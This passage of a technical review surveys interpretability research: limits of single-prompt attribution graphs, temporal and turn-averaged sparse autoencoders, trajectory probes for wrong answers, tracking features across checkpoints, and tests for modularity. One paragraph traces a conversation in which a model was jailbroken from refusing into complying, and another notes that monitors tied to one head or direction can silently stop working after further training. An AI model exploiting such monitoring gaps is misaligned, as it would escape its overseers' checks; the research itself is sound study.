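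*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how a graph for one prompt can mislead. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model predicted the same next token as the original 59% of the time. Goodfire then built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Other researchers had already found neurons that handle this task for any starting year by promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones.

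Goodfire tested the graph's most influential latents on about 100 starting years. One promoted numbers above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and a third only for 1711. One fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, surprisingly, promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active between opposites in text, as in "pros and cons".

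Someone who saw only the 1711 graph might label all the helpful latents "greater than", although none of them implements the general rule. Goodfire suggest that combining graphs for many starting years might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the one earlier researchers found. Goodfire measured each latent's effect on the output separately, so the latents might also follow the rule more closely as a group than any does alone.

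Ameisen and colleagues found similarly narrow latents in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. A graph for any one prompt would have contained a latent one could reasonably label "say 'during'", but the label would have been wrong for some of the others. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. Grouping latents into supernodes hides this problem on a given prompt, but makes it harder to check whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

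Ameisen and colleagues started with the graph for 36 + 59, then looked at every sum of two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 of these, so they could record exactly when each latent was active. Most of the fixed weights among the latents that took part made sense, and the pattern from 36 + 59 recurred. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from a latent for 6 + 9 and from one for 7 + 8. Their general claim about how Haiku adds therefore rests on all of these sums.

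Even so, the researchers had mislabelled several of these latents when they relied only on ordinary text. For instance, they had thought the latent for 6 + 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible prompt for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, so researchers can't catch such mistakes there by testing them all. A graph of one refusal can identify latents worth testing on other requests, but it can't show that the model refuses those requests for the same reason.

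## What is lost when one token or one checkpoint is studied alone

A model that writes a 500-word answer produces hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before, and an attribution graph covers only one of them. Training produces the model itself through many thousands of small changes to its weights. One could therefore object that a network is an ongoing process and that a named feature describes only one moment of it. The strength of this objection depends on what the model carries over from one step to the next.

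### How a transformer carries information forward

Suppose a model has read "Anna opened the door with her" and outputs "left". The program adds "left" to the text and applies the same layers, with the same weights, to the new token. At every layer, the attention heads need the key and value vectors of the earlier positions. The program saved these in a store called the *cache* when it processed those positions. Each step therefore has the form

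(output, new cache) = F(latest token, old cache)

where F never changes. The latest token is the model's own previous output, so two things carry information forward: the cache and the text.

The key-value cache and the generated text carry information to later tokens differently. An attention head in layer 20 reads keys and values computed from the residual stream as it entered layer 20 at earlier positions. If the model works something out in layer 40 at one token, the cache can pass it on only to layers after 40. The text has no such limit, because each generated token enters at the first layer. A model that writes down the intermediate steps of a calculation can therefore feed results from its last layers back into its first ones.

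The text also determines everything in the cache. Running the model again on the same text gives the same keys and values, apart from rounding, so an ordinary transformer doesn't build up a private memory as it writes. Steering is an exception, because the altered keys and values stay in the cache and can affect later tokens. Studying one activation misses the other positions and the relations between them, but a researcher could record all of these.

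A single activation can still hold a lot of information about earlier tokens, because attention copies it there. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier findings that the activation at a full stop holds summary information about the sentence before it, and that models concentrate information about a name at its last token. The full stop after "Anna opened the door with her left hand" might therefore represent who did what. But that activation doesn't show whether the model computed this at the full stop or several tokens earlier, or whether attention heads at later tokens will read it from the full stop. If a researcher erases Anna's identity from the activation at the full stop, heads in the next sentence can still retrieve it from the token "Anna".

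### What the SAE loss assumes about neighbouring tokens

A standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove that this amounts to an assumption about language. Over a text of T tokens, the SAE's loss simply adds up the squared error and the sparsity penalty λS(zₜ) of each token. In Bayesian terms, minimising this loss means looking for the most probable codes given the activations. The squared error measures how well the codes fit. The penalty acts as a *prior*, a statement of how likely each set of codes is before anyone looks at the activations:

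P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T))

A probability that splits into a product like this describes independent events. If a "chemistry" latent has been active for 50 tokens in a row, most people would expect it to be active on the 51st, but the prior gives it the same probability as on a random token from a random document. Shuffling all the tokens in the training data would not change the loss.

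The proof concerns the training objective, and the trained SAE's codes needn't be independent. If 51 activations all contain the chemistry direction, the squared error pushes the SAE to use the chemistry latent for all 51. The independence assumption matters most when different codes fit about equally well, such as "blue" plus "square" and the single latent "blue square". Nothing in the loss favours the code used one token earlier. The sparsity penalty also applies to the same topic again at every token, which leaves less room for new information.

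The same prior applies at every position, so it also assumes that the number of active latents doesn't depend on a token's position in the text. A TopK SAE uses exactly k latents at the third token and at the five-hundredth. Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by estimating the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary between texts. It rose steadily with position, but hardly changed in artificial data whose statistics stay constant over time. A value of k that is large enough early in a text may therefore be too small later, and the SAE then tends to split up curves, as an earlier section described. This problem is milder in BatchTopK, which has a more flexible limit.

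Lubana and colleagues also measured how closely a combination of the preceding tokens' activations could match the current one. With 500 tokens of context, the best combination explained up to 80% of the variance. Part of that comes from having so many vectors to combine. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of a random vector. The method also chooses the combination after seeing the current activation, so it would explain more than a forecast made in advance. The 80% figure is how much of the activation lies in directions that the context had already used.

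### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative to the standard SAE, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, gives each activation two codes that share one dictionary:

hₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention module computes the predictable code pₜ as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens, using the current activation as its query. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from the remainder, hₜ − Dpₜ, and only this novel code has to be sparse.

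For example, suppose the first entry of an activation tracks the topic and the other two track the current word. Two tokens have the activations (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), and the next has (4, 1, 3). Averaging the first two gives (4, 1, 1), and subtracting this from the third leaves (0, 0, 2) for the novel code. The topic makes up most of the third activation, but it no longer uses any sparse latents.

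On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAEs, with a normalised error on stories of 0.139, compared with 0.152 for BatchTopK. The predictable part made up at least about three quarters of the reconstruction's length. The novel part contained most of the variation between tokens and explained about 65% of the variance by itself, compared with 11% to 17% for the predictable part.

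To see what standard SAEs miss, Lubana and colleagues divided the activations for a text into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and compared each with the codes. The scores below run from 0 (no similarity in structure) to 1:

| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs (three types) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
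| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard SAEs mix the fast and slow halves together, favouring the fast half but keeping a fair amount of the slow half. The new method mainly separates them.

In 50 short stories written by GPT-5 with clear breaks between events, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they belonged to the same event. Grouping tokens by these codes roughly recovered the events of a children's story. Grouping them by standard SAE codes mostly put together similar words from all over the story, such as every "and".

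Garden-path sentences mislead a reader about their grammar. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb meaning "crew", and "the old" is its subject. Grouping words by their predictable codes linked "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while SAE codes suggested the misleading reading. Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that the model has to allow for both readings until the object appears, so the verb should resemble the subject phrase about equally in both kinds of sentence. The similarity was 0.47 in one kind and 0.44 in the other for the predictable code, but 0.05 and 0.44 for a BatchTopK SAE.

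This comparison is harder to interpret than the groupings. A code that barely represented the ambiguity would also give similar numbers for both kinds of sentence, and the SAE's large change might accurately reflect a difference in the model.

Lubana and colleagues took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats and plotted the codes in two dimensions. Only the predictable code clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. Its path through a conversation was also far smoother, scoring about 2 on a measure of crookedness, against 25 to 30 for SAEs. But the predictable code is a weighted mixture of past codes, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all the same past tokens. If 100 tokens have equal weight, the next one can change the average by only about 1%. A plain running average of the activations would also trace a smooth path, so the smoothness is weak evidence about the model. The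 separation of speakers and the match with events are better evidence, because smoothing alone doesn't determine where the code should change.

The method assumes that the novel codes are independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues admit may be wrong. It also relies on a single attention layer to find everything predictable. During training, the two codes compete to explain the same activation, and in some runs the novel code suddenly took over and made the predictable code useless. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable code never came to dominate. Lubana and colleagues suspect that late layers discard context that is no longer useful, in which case standard SAEs might suit those layers quite well.

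The gain also comes in the predictable code, which has no list of features. This code can activate any number of dictionary entries at once, and researchers study it through its overall shape. The novel latents have labels such as "optimism" and "slang", much like ordinary SAE latents. Lubana and colleagues suggest that features may be better understood as low-dimensional shapes that evolve over time than as fixed directions.

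### One description for a whole turn

The number of codes a researcher has to read is a practical problem in long transcripts, and *Temporal Feature Analysis* doesn't reduce it. Anthropic note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Der and colleagues instead trained an SAE on the residual stream averaged over each *turn*, meaning all the tokens of one message from the user or the assistant. Averaging tends to cancel out what varies from word to word and keep what persists through the turn.

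Der and colleagues trained a turn-averaged SAE and a standard one on Qwen 2.5 7B, each with 32,768 latents. In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluding digits. The standard SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, and none was about the mistake. Der and colleagues chose their examples because the contrast was clear, so the broader tests matter more.

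In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the labels of each SAE's most active latents on 2,000 turns. The standard SAE has a separate code for every token, so Der and colleagues either summed each latent's activations over the turn or took their maximum.

| Test | Turn-averaged | Standard, sum | Standard, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the right turn among ten | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
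| Comparisons won on how completely the labels describe the turn | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Similarity of the labels to a summary of the turn | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 |

The standard SAE is better at identifying a turn, because a rare word is often enough. The turn-averaged SAE gives a fuller description, but the size of its lead is uncertain. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the format, Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged labels fell to 49%, no better than chance. They concluded that Sonnet is an unreliable judge under that setting. Three other settings favoured the turn-averaged SAE, with preference rates between 63% and 83%. Its advantage is small in the last row of the table, which doesn't rely on a judge.

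Averaging also discards timing. If an assistant begins a turn by refusing and ends it by complying, a turn-averaged latent has a single value for both halves. The turn-averaged SAE also fails to reconstruct individual tokens, with a normalised error of 1.8, whereas always predicting zero would score 1. To keep both levels, Der and colleagues trained a *nested* SAE in which half of the latents have to reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token. Its error on tokens was almost as low as the standard SAE's (0.167 against 0.162), but its labels described turns less completely.

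Another way to favour lasting features is to reward latents for staying active. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) set aside a fifth of an SAE's latents and added a loss term that makes their activations similar on adjacent tokens and different between unrelated texts. (The 2026 version of *Priors in Time* uses the name "Temporal SAE" for a different method of its own.) On exam questions, these latents grouped tokens by subject, such as medicine or European history, even though the SAE was trained without subject labels. The remaining latents grouped tokens by part of speech. The method assumes that high-level properties stay nearly constant through a text, but Der and colleagues object that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions. They therefore average over a turn instead of requiring neighbours to match.

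### Paths through the layers

A snapshot of one layer leaves out how the activation changed on its way through the network. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to use these changes to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each token and layer, they computed the displacement

dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

which is what the attention and MLP steps of that layer added to the residual stream. They put the displacements for all layers and tokens into one long sequence and trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

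Simple measures of the path, such as its speed or curvature, hadn't worked consistently, but the LSTM did better. With Llama 3.1 8B, Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM on ARC-Challenge, a dataset of science questions, and tested it on eight other datasets. Its average accuracy was 79.3%, against 70.5% for a linear classifier that used one middle layer.

The comparison gives the LSTM more data and a more flexible classifier, so Damirchi and colleagues also tried reduced versions:

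| Trained on ARC-Challenge | Average accuracy on the other sets |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one layer | 70.5% |
| LSTM, all tokens but one layer | 70.4% |
| LSTM, all layers but only the last token | 73.7% |
| Order-blind network, all displacements | 73.2% |
| LSTM, all displacements | 79.3% |
| LSTM, all activations instead of displacements | 83.6% |

The LSTM was no better than the linear classifier when both had one layer, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain. The order of the displacements also helps. The last row fits poorly with the claim that displacements reveal the process of reasoning while raw activations mostly reveal words. Raw activations transferred better than displacements from ARC-Challenge, very slightly better from its easier companion set, and worse only from OpenBookQA (69.9% for raw activations, 76.8% for displacements). The two kinds of input also don't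 differ much in content, because adding up a token's displacements to any layer gives its activation at that layer, minus the vector it started with.

One of the scores is also hard to believe. The LSTM trained on science questions scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Some quirk of the format may have made the task easy. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's average lead over the linear classifier falls from 8.8 percentage points to about 4.2.

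*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier layers to improve SAEs. It fits a linear map, plus a constant, from one layer's activations to a later layer's, then trains the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. This keeps SAEs in different layers from each using latents to represent the same information. The method resembles the split between predictable and novel codes in *Priors in Time*, but it predicts from earlier layers instead of earlier tokens.

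### Better predictors or new mechanisms

*Truth as a Trajectory* uses an LSTM to detect wrong answers. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that what the LSTM learned remains implicit, and they leave it to future work to find out which heads or layers cause a wrong answer's path to diverge. The LSTM may be useful without that explanation, but it doesn't identify a part of the model or an operation that the model performs.

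*Priors in Time* comes closer in one experiment. Lubana and colleagues assigned common words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small network, took a random walk of 500 steps through it, and gave the resulting list of words to Gemma. The model began to predict words linked to the current one. The links were random, so it must have worked them out from the prompt. The predictable codes clearly reproduced the layout of the network, while standard SAE codes did so only partly. The researchers then replaced the last word's representation with that of another word. When they did this using the predictable code, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed such edits. So the predictable code captures something the model uses in this task, though not reliably. For stories, garden-path sentences and dialogue, the paper's evidence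 is about similarity between codes.

Der and colleagues went furthest in testing causes, by building attribution graphs with one node per latent, layer and turn. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, studied at four layers with 128 active latents each, such a graph needs about 5,000 nodes, against 128,000 with a separate node for every token. In one 14-turn conversation, the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. The researchers traced the repetition back to a latent for jailbreak prompts, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph from the standard SAE led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The first explanation is much easier to believe but not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers assembled it by hand for a single conversation.

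Their measurements on 300 other conversations support the opposite conclusion. They added a small vector along one latent's direction throughout a turn and compared the effect on later latents with the graph's prediction. The direction of the effect almost always matched for every type of SAE, but the turn-averaged graphs were worst at predicting its size. These graphs also had the lowest completeness and replacement scores, meaning they attributed the most influence to error nodes, while the nested SAE had the highest scores. Another test used eight questions, each about one paragraph of a long set of instructions. The share of influence that the graphs traced to the right paragraph rose by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and all three types of SAE did about equally well.

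The SAE that best described turns therefore explained the least of the computation behind them. A summary of a turn can be correct and useful even if the model never computes an average over the turn. To show that a slowly changing code is part of a mechanism, researchers could change it at all the stored positions where it appears. They would then check that the model treats the following text as belonging to a different event or speaker and still keeps track of the individual words.

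### Following features through training

While a model writes an answer, F stays the same and the text grows. Training changes F itself, so even a complete record of every token at one checkpoint doesn't show whether a part will still exist at the next.

The obvious way to follow a feature across checkpoints is to train an SAE on each one and match latents by the angle between their directions. One reason a match can fail is that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different dictionaries, even at a single checkpoint. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that this problem can last long after reconstruction stops improving. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It reached 0.73, about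 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. Liu observed the same gap between reconstruction and reproducibility in three Pythia models.

Attributing a change to the model therefore requires comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint. If these share 42% of their latents, and SAEs from two different checkpoints share 40%, the model may hardly have changed. If the second figure is 10%, the model probably has changed. Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE makes latents easier to match, but some of the continuity may then come from the shared starting point. A crosscoder avoids separate matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints, in which each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The lengths of these vectors can show when a feature appears or fades.

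A feature's direction can also drift while its role stays the same. Suppose the direction turns 5 degrees between each checkpoint and the next, always the same way, and the later layers adjust to read the new direction. The directions at neighbouring checkpoints then have a cosine similarity of 0.996. After ten steps the direction has turned 50 degrees, and its similarity to the original is 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Whether it is still the same feature depends on whether one identifies a feature by its direction or by what the network does with it.

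### The same algorithm in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuits for several simple tasks, including indirect object identification, through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the kinds of attention heads behind them appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Afterwards, the heads doing a particular job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

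This can happen because the training loss depends only on the model's output, not on which head supplies a contribution. If two heads together have to add 4 to the score for "Mary", the loss is the same whether they contribute 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. Updates that reduce the loss on other tasks can then shift the contribution from one head to the other. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small show that a model can have several heads capable of the same function.

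The result supports a claim about function, such as "the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one". It counts against treating a particular head as the permanent location of that function, because the function can persist while the heads that perform it change.

A head could be a clean module at one checkpoint even if another head takes over its job after more training. Conversely, a head might keep its role throughout training but take part in so many other tasks that nobody could remove it safely.

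Some of the turnover in heads between checkpoints could be noise, because circuit searches on a single model already vary with the sample of prompts. Repeating the search several times at each checkpoint would show how much. An algorithm described in broad terms can also persist almost automatically. Any model that reliably completes these sentences has to distinguish the repeated name from the other one, so finding that step at every checkpoint is weak evidence of a stable mechanism. Finding the same intermediate steps each time, such as a signal for the position of the repeated name, is stronger evidence, because a model could complete the sentences without them.

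Developers often train a released model further. If they monitor it through one head or direction, they need to repeat the causal tests on the new weights, because the behaviour can stay the same after that head or direction has stopped producing it.

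## Tests for modules in trained networks

A network could carry out the same algorithm at every checkpoint without having separate parts, so several groups have tested trained networks for modules directly. The idea behind most of these tests goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

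Simon's example was a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. One can therefore study each room on its own in the short run, and needs to know only the rooms' average temperatures in the long run.

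Near-decomposability comes in degrees, because the interactions between parts can be weaker or stronger. To apply the idea to a neural network, researchers also have to decide what counts as an interaction. They have used the size of the weights between neurons, the weights that two tasks share, and the damage to one function when they remove the part responsible for another. A network can look modular by one of these standards but not by the others.

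### Cutting the network as a graph

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node. Neurons in adjacent layers have an edge between them, whose strength is the absolute value of their weight. An algorithm divides the neurons into k clusters X₁ to X_k, looking for a division with a low *normalised cut*:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

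W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the edge strengths at every neuron in X, so it counts edges inside the cluster twice. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connections that lead out of it.

Suppose two input neurons each connect to two output neurons, with a weight of 4 to their own partner and 1 to the other's. If each pair of partners is a cluster, the edges leaving each cluster have a total weight of 2 and each cluster has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If all four weights were 2.5, the n-cut would be 5/10 + 5/10 = 1.

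A low n-cut proves little by itself, because some arrangements of weights are easy to cut by chance. This matters especially after *pruning*, which in this study set 90% of the weights to zero. The study therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled copy. A trained network passed if its n-cut was lower than those of all 320 copies. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small images:

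| Images | Networks that passed | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Passed when trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

*Dropout* switches off random neurons during training. Of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without it, five were harder to cut than any of their shuffled copies.

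Even the networks that passed were much less modular than Simon's building. The study used four clusters, so an n-cut of 1.88 means that on average 47% of a cluster's connections led out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The study describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

Experiments on random images with random labels suggest that clusters come from learning. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were mostly no easier to cut than their shuffled copies. When the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks that memorised it passed the test, with the same average n-cut as networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. But random labels have no obvious subtasks for different clusters to handle, so a network can pass without any clear division of labour.

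Filan, Casper and colleagues replaced the 2020 study with a broader one, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), so the earlier study is now mainly of historical interest. In the newer study, six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were all easier to cut than nearly all their shuffled copies. A medium-sized CIFAR-10 classifier usually failed this test, except when the team combined pruning with dropout.

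Filan and colleagues also tested whether separate tasks produce clusters. They trained networks on images that contained two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same and the network had to identify the digit. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could use separate neurons to process each digit. Networks trained on the second version had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled copies, although their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the first. This is some evidence that clusters reflect separate tasks, but only if clustering is measured relative to the shuffled copies.

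A network fails the graph test if its shuffled copies are as easy to divide into clusters as the network itself. A network that fails may still have modules, because the graph represents each neuron as an indivisible unit. The network could keep two functions in separate directions that each involve every neuron, and its graph would look like one dense cluster.

### Which weights a task needs

A more direct approach is to start with a function and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this by training *weight masks*. They froze a trained network and multiplied each weight wᵢ by a number bᵢ that was either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Training adjusted only the probability of keeping each weight, written σ(lᵢ), to minimise

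loss on the chosen task + α(l₁ + l₂ + …)

The second term pushes every probability down, so a weight should keep a high probability only if the task requires it. The researchers kept the weights whose final probability was above one half. They limited the mask's values to 0 and 1 because a mask that could rescale the weights might change the network's function instead of finding the existing one.

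Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks *specialise*, using different weights for different functions, and whether they *reuse* weights, performing the same function in two places with the same weights. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations had the same inputs and outputs, which should encourage the networks to share weights. The networks nevertheless shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at either end, so they specialised to some extent. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other.

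To test reuse, researchers trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks could have used one adder for both sums, but they learned a separate one for each. When the researchers removed the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, accuracy on the first sum fell to 2% and accuracy on the second stayed at 100%.

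The two adders are good modules by this report's standard, since removing either leaves the other largely intact. But neither is "the network's addition module", because without it the network could still add the inputs that the other handles. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same function again because routing different inputs to the same weights is hard to learn.

Csordás and colleagues found something similar with SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on data that left out certain combinations, such as "jump" with any other word. The masked networks did badly on those combinations. The researchers argue that if the full networks had applied one general rule for "twice", the weights for that rule should have survived the masking. They conclude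 that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations.

That conclusion is less secure than the result for the two adders. The penalty rewards any small set of weights that works on the mask's training data, and a shortcut might be smaller than the general rule that the full network uses. Isolated circuits can likewise do a task by a method the full model doesn't use. For the adders, the researchers also removed the weights from the full network, which gave better evidence that it depended on them.

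They did a similar removal test on image classifiers, where they found weights that a classifier needed for only one class. Removing these weights greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected the rest. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the classifier tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The classes presumably shared the weights for recognising such backgrounds, so "the aeroplane weights" were only the part of aeroplane recognition that no other class used.

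A mask shows no specialisation if it also preserves performance on the other task, and the masks for two instances of the same function show no reuse if they barely overlap.

### Clusters by input and clusters by effect

Researchers can also group neurons by function, but the groups depend on whether researchers compare the neurons' inputs or their effects. Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier both respond to a loop at the top of the image, but one raises the score for 8 and the other for 9. The two neurons would be in the same group if researchers compared inputs, but not if they compared effects.

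Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often grouping neurons by similar input agrees with grouping them by similar effect in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. To measure similarity by input, they checked whether two neurons' activations vary together across images and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same pixels. To measure similarity by effect, they compared how the neurons change the output scores. Their second measure of effect was based on the engineer Hod Lipson's definition of modularity, under which a part is less modular the more its effect depends on things outside it.

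One can write Lipson's idea as a second derivative. If a network's loss is L = a + b, raising a by 1 raises L by 1 whatever b is, so ∂²L/∂a∂b = 0. If L = ab, raising a by 1 raises L by b, so the second derivative is 1. Two neurons with a large second derivative should go in the same cluster, because the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

Lange and colleagues found that the two input-based measures produced similar clusters, as did the two effect-based measures, but the input-based clusters had little in common with the effect-based ones. The mismatch already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Neurons that respond to the same things therefore don't necessarily do the same job, as one would expect from the Apollo researchers' distinction between features of the activations and features of the model.

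Dropout also greatly raised Lange and colleagues' modularity score, which compares similarity within clusters to what one would expect by chance. They had expected dropout to make networks less modular, since it encourages them to spread each function over many neurons. Dropout had turned groups of neurons into near-copies of one another, presumably so that the network still worked when some were switched off. Clusters of near-copies score highly but have little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. Lange and colleagues think this copying may also explain why dropout made networks so much easier to cut in the graph tests.

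### Removing directions instead of neurons

Neurologists test whether two abilities are separate by studying brain damage. They look for a *double dissociation*, in which, for example, damage to one region impairs face recognition but not reading, and damage to another impairs reading but not face recognition. The first result alone might only mean that reading is the easier task, but both together mean that the two abilities must depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

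Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that researchers have often missed double dissociations in artificial networks because they removed neurons. Two functions might occupy separate *subspaces*, groups of directions that each involve many neurons. For example, suppose one neuron has the value a + b and another has a − b, and the first task needs a while the second needs b. Removing either neuron harms both tasks, but removing the direction for a harms only the first task.

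They multiply the activation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks: z_A for the first function, z_B for the second, and a remainder. They then set one block to zero, convert the result back with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue. Three kinds of matrix correspond to three degrees of modularity:

- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if the functions use different neurons.
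- A *rotation* can mix neurons but keeps all lengths and angles the same, so it requires the two functions to use subspaces at right angles.
- A general *invertible* map can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces can be at other angles.

The third kind can succeed where the second fails. For example, the politeness and formality directions from an earlier section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are not perpendicular, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. But the map that takes (x, y) to (x − 0.75y, 1.25y) sends politeness to (1, 0) and formality to (0, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero then removes politeness and leaves formality unchanged.

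Saha and colleagues score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two side effects

Negative values count as 0. A network therefore fails the test if removing either part harms the wrong task at least as much as the removal with the smaller intended effect harms the right one.

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists use in experiments. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Earlier researchers had found that networks with a softplus activation function (a smooth version of ReLU) developed specialised neurons, while those with tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, mostly didn't. They had concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular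 structure. For these two tasks, the scores were:

| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that vary most on one task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to assign the neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A score of 0.47 means that each removal lowered accuracy on its own task by at least 47 percentage points more than either removal lowered accuracy on the wrong task. These figures come from ablation in the running network, so they are evidence about what the network depends on. (The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search doesn't always find the best map, since every rotation is also an invertible map.)

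A second experiment used ten tanh networks that saw moving coloured dots, in effect, and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Neither neurons nor rotations produced a dissociation here, but invertible maps did:

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
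| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the motion subspace the networks did little better than chance on motion. The last row shows that both tasks also depended on the remainder. In the earlier comparison, the two subspaces are like the radio and the heater, and the remainder is like a battery that both need.

The score levelled off once each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, and no single direction had a comparable effect. Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77) and another for colour (0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Calling the first direction "the motion feature" would describe what it tracked but wrongly imply that the networks needed it. Steering with single SAE latents has many side effects, which are also compatible with modular subspaces because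 one latent may not line up with a subspace or may cover too little of it.

### Whether the search could create the separation

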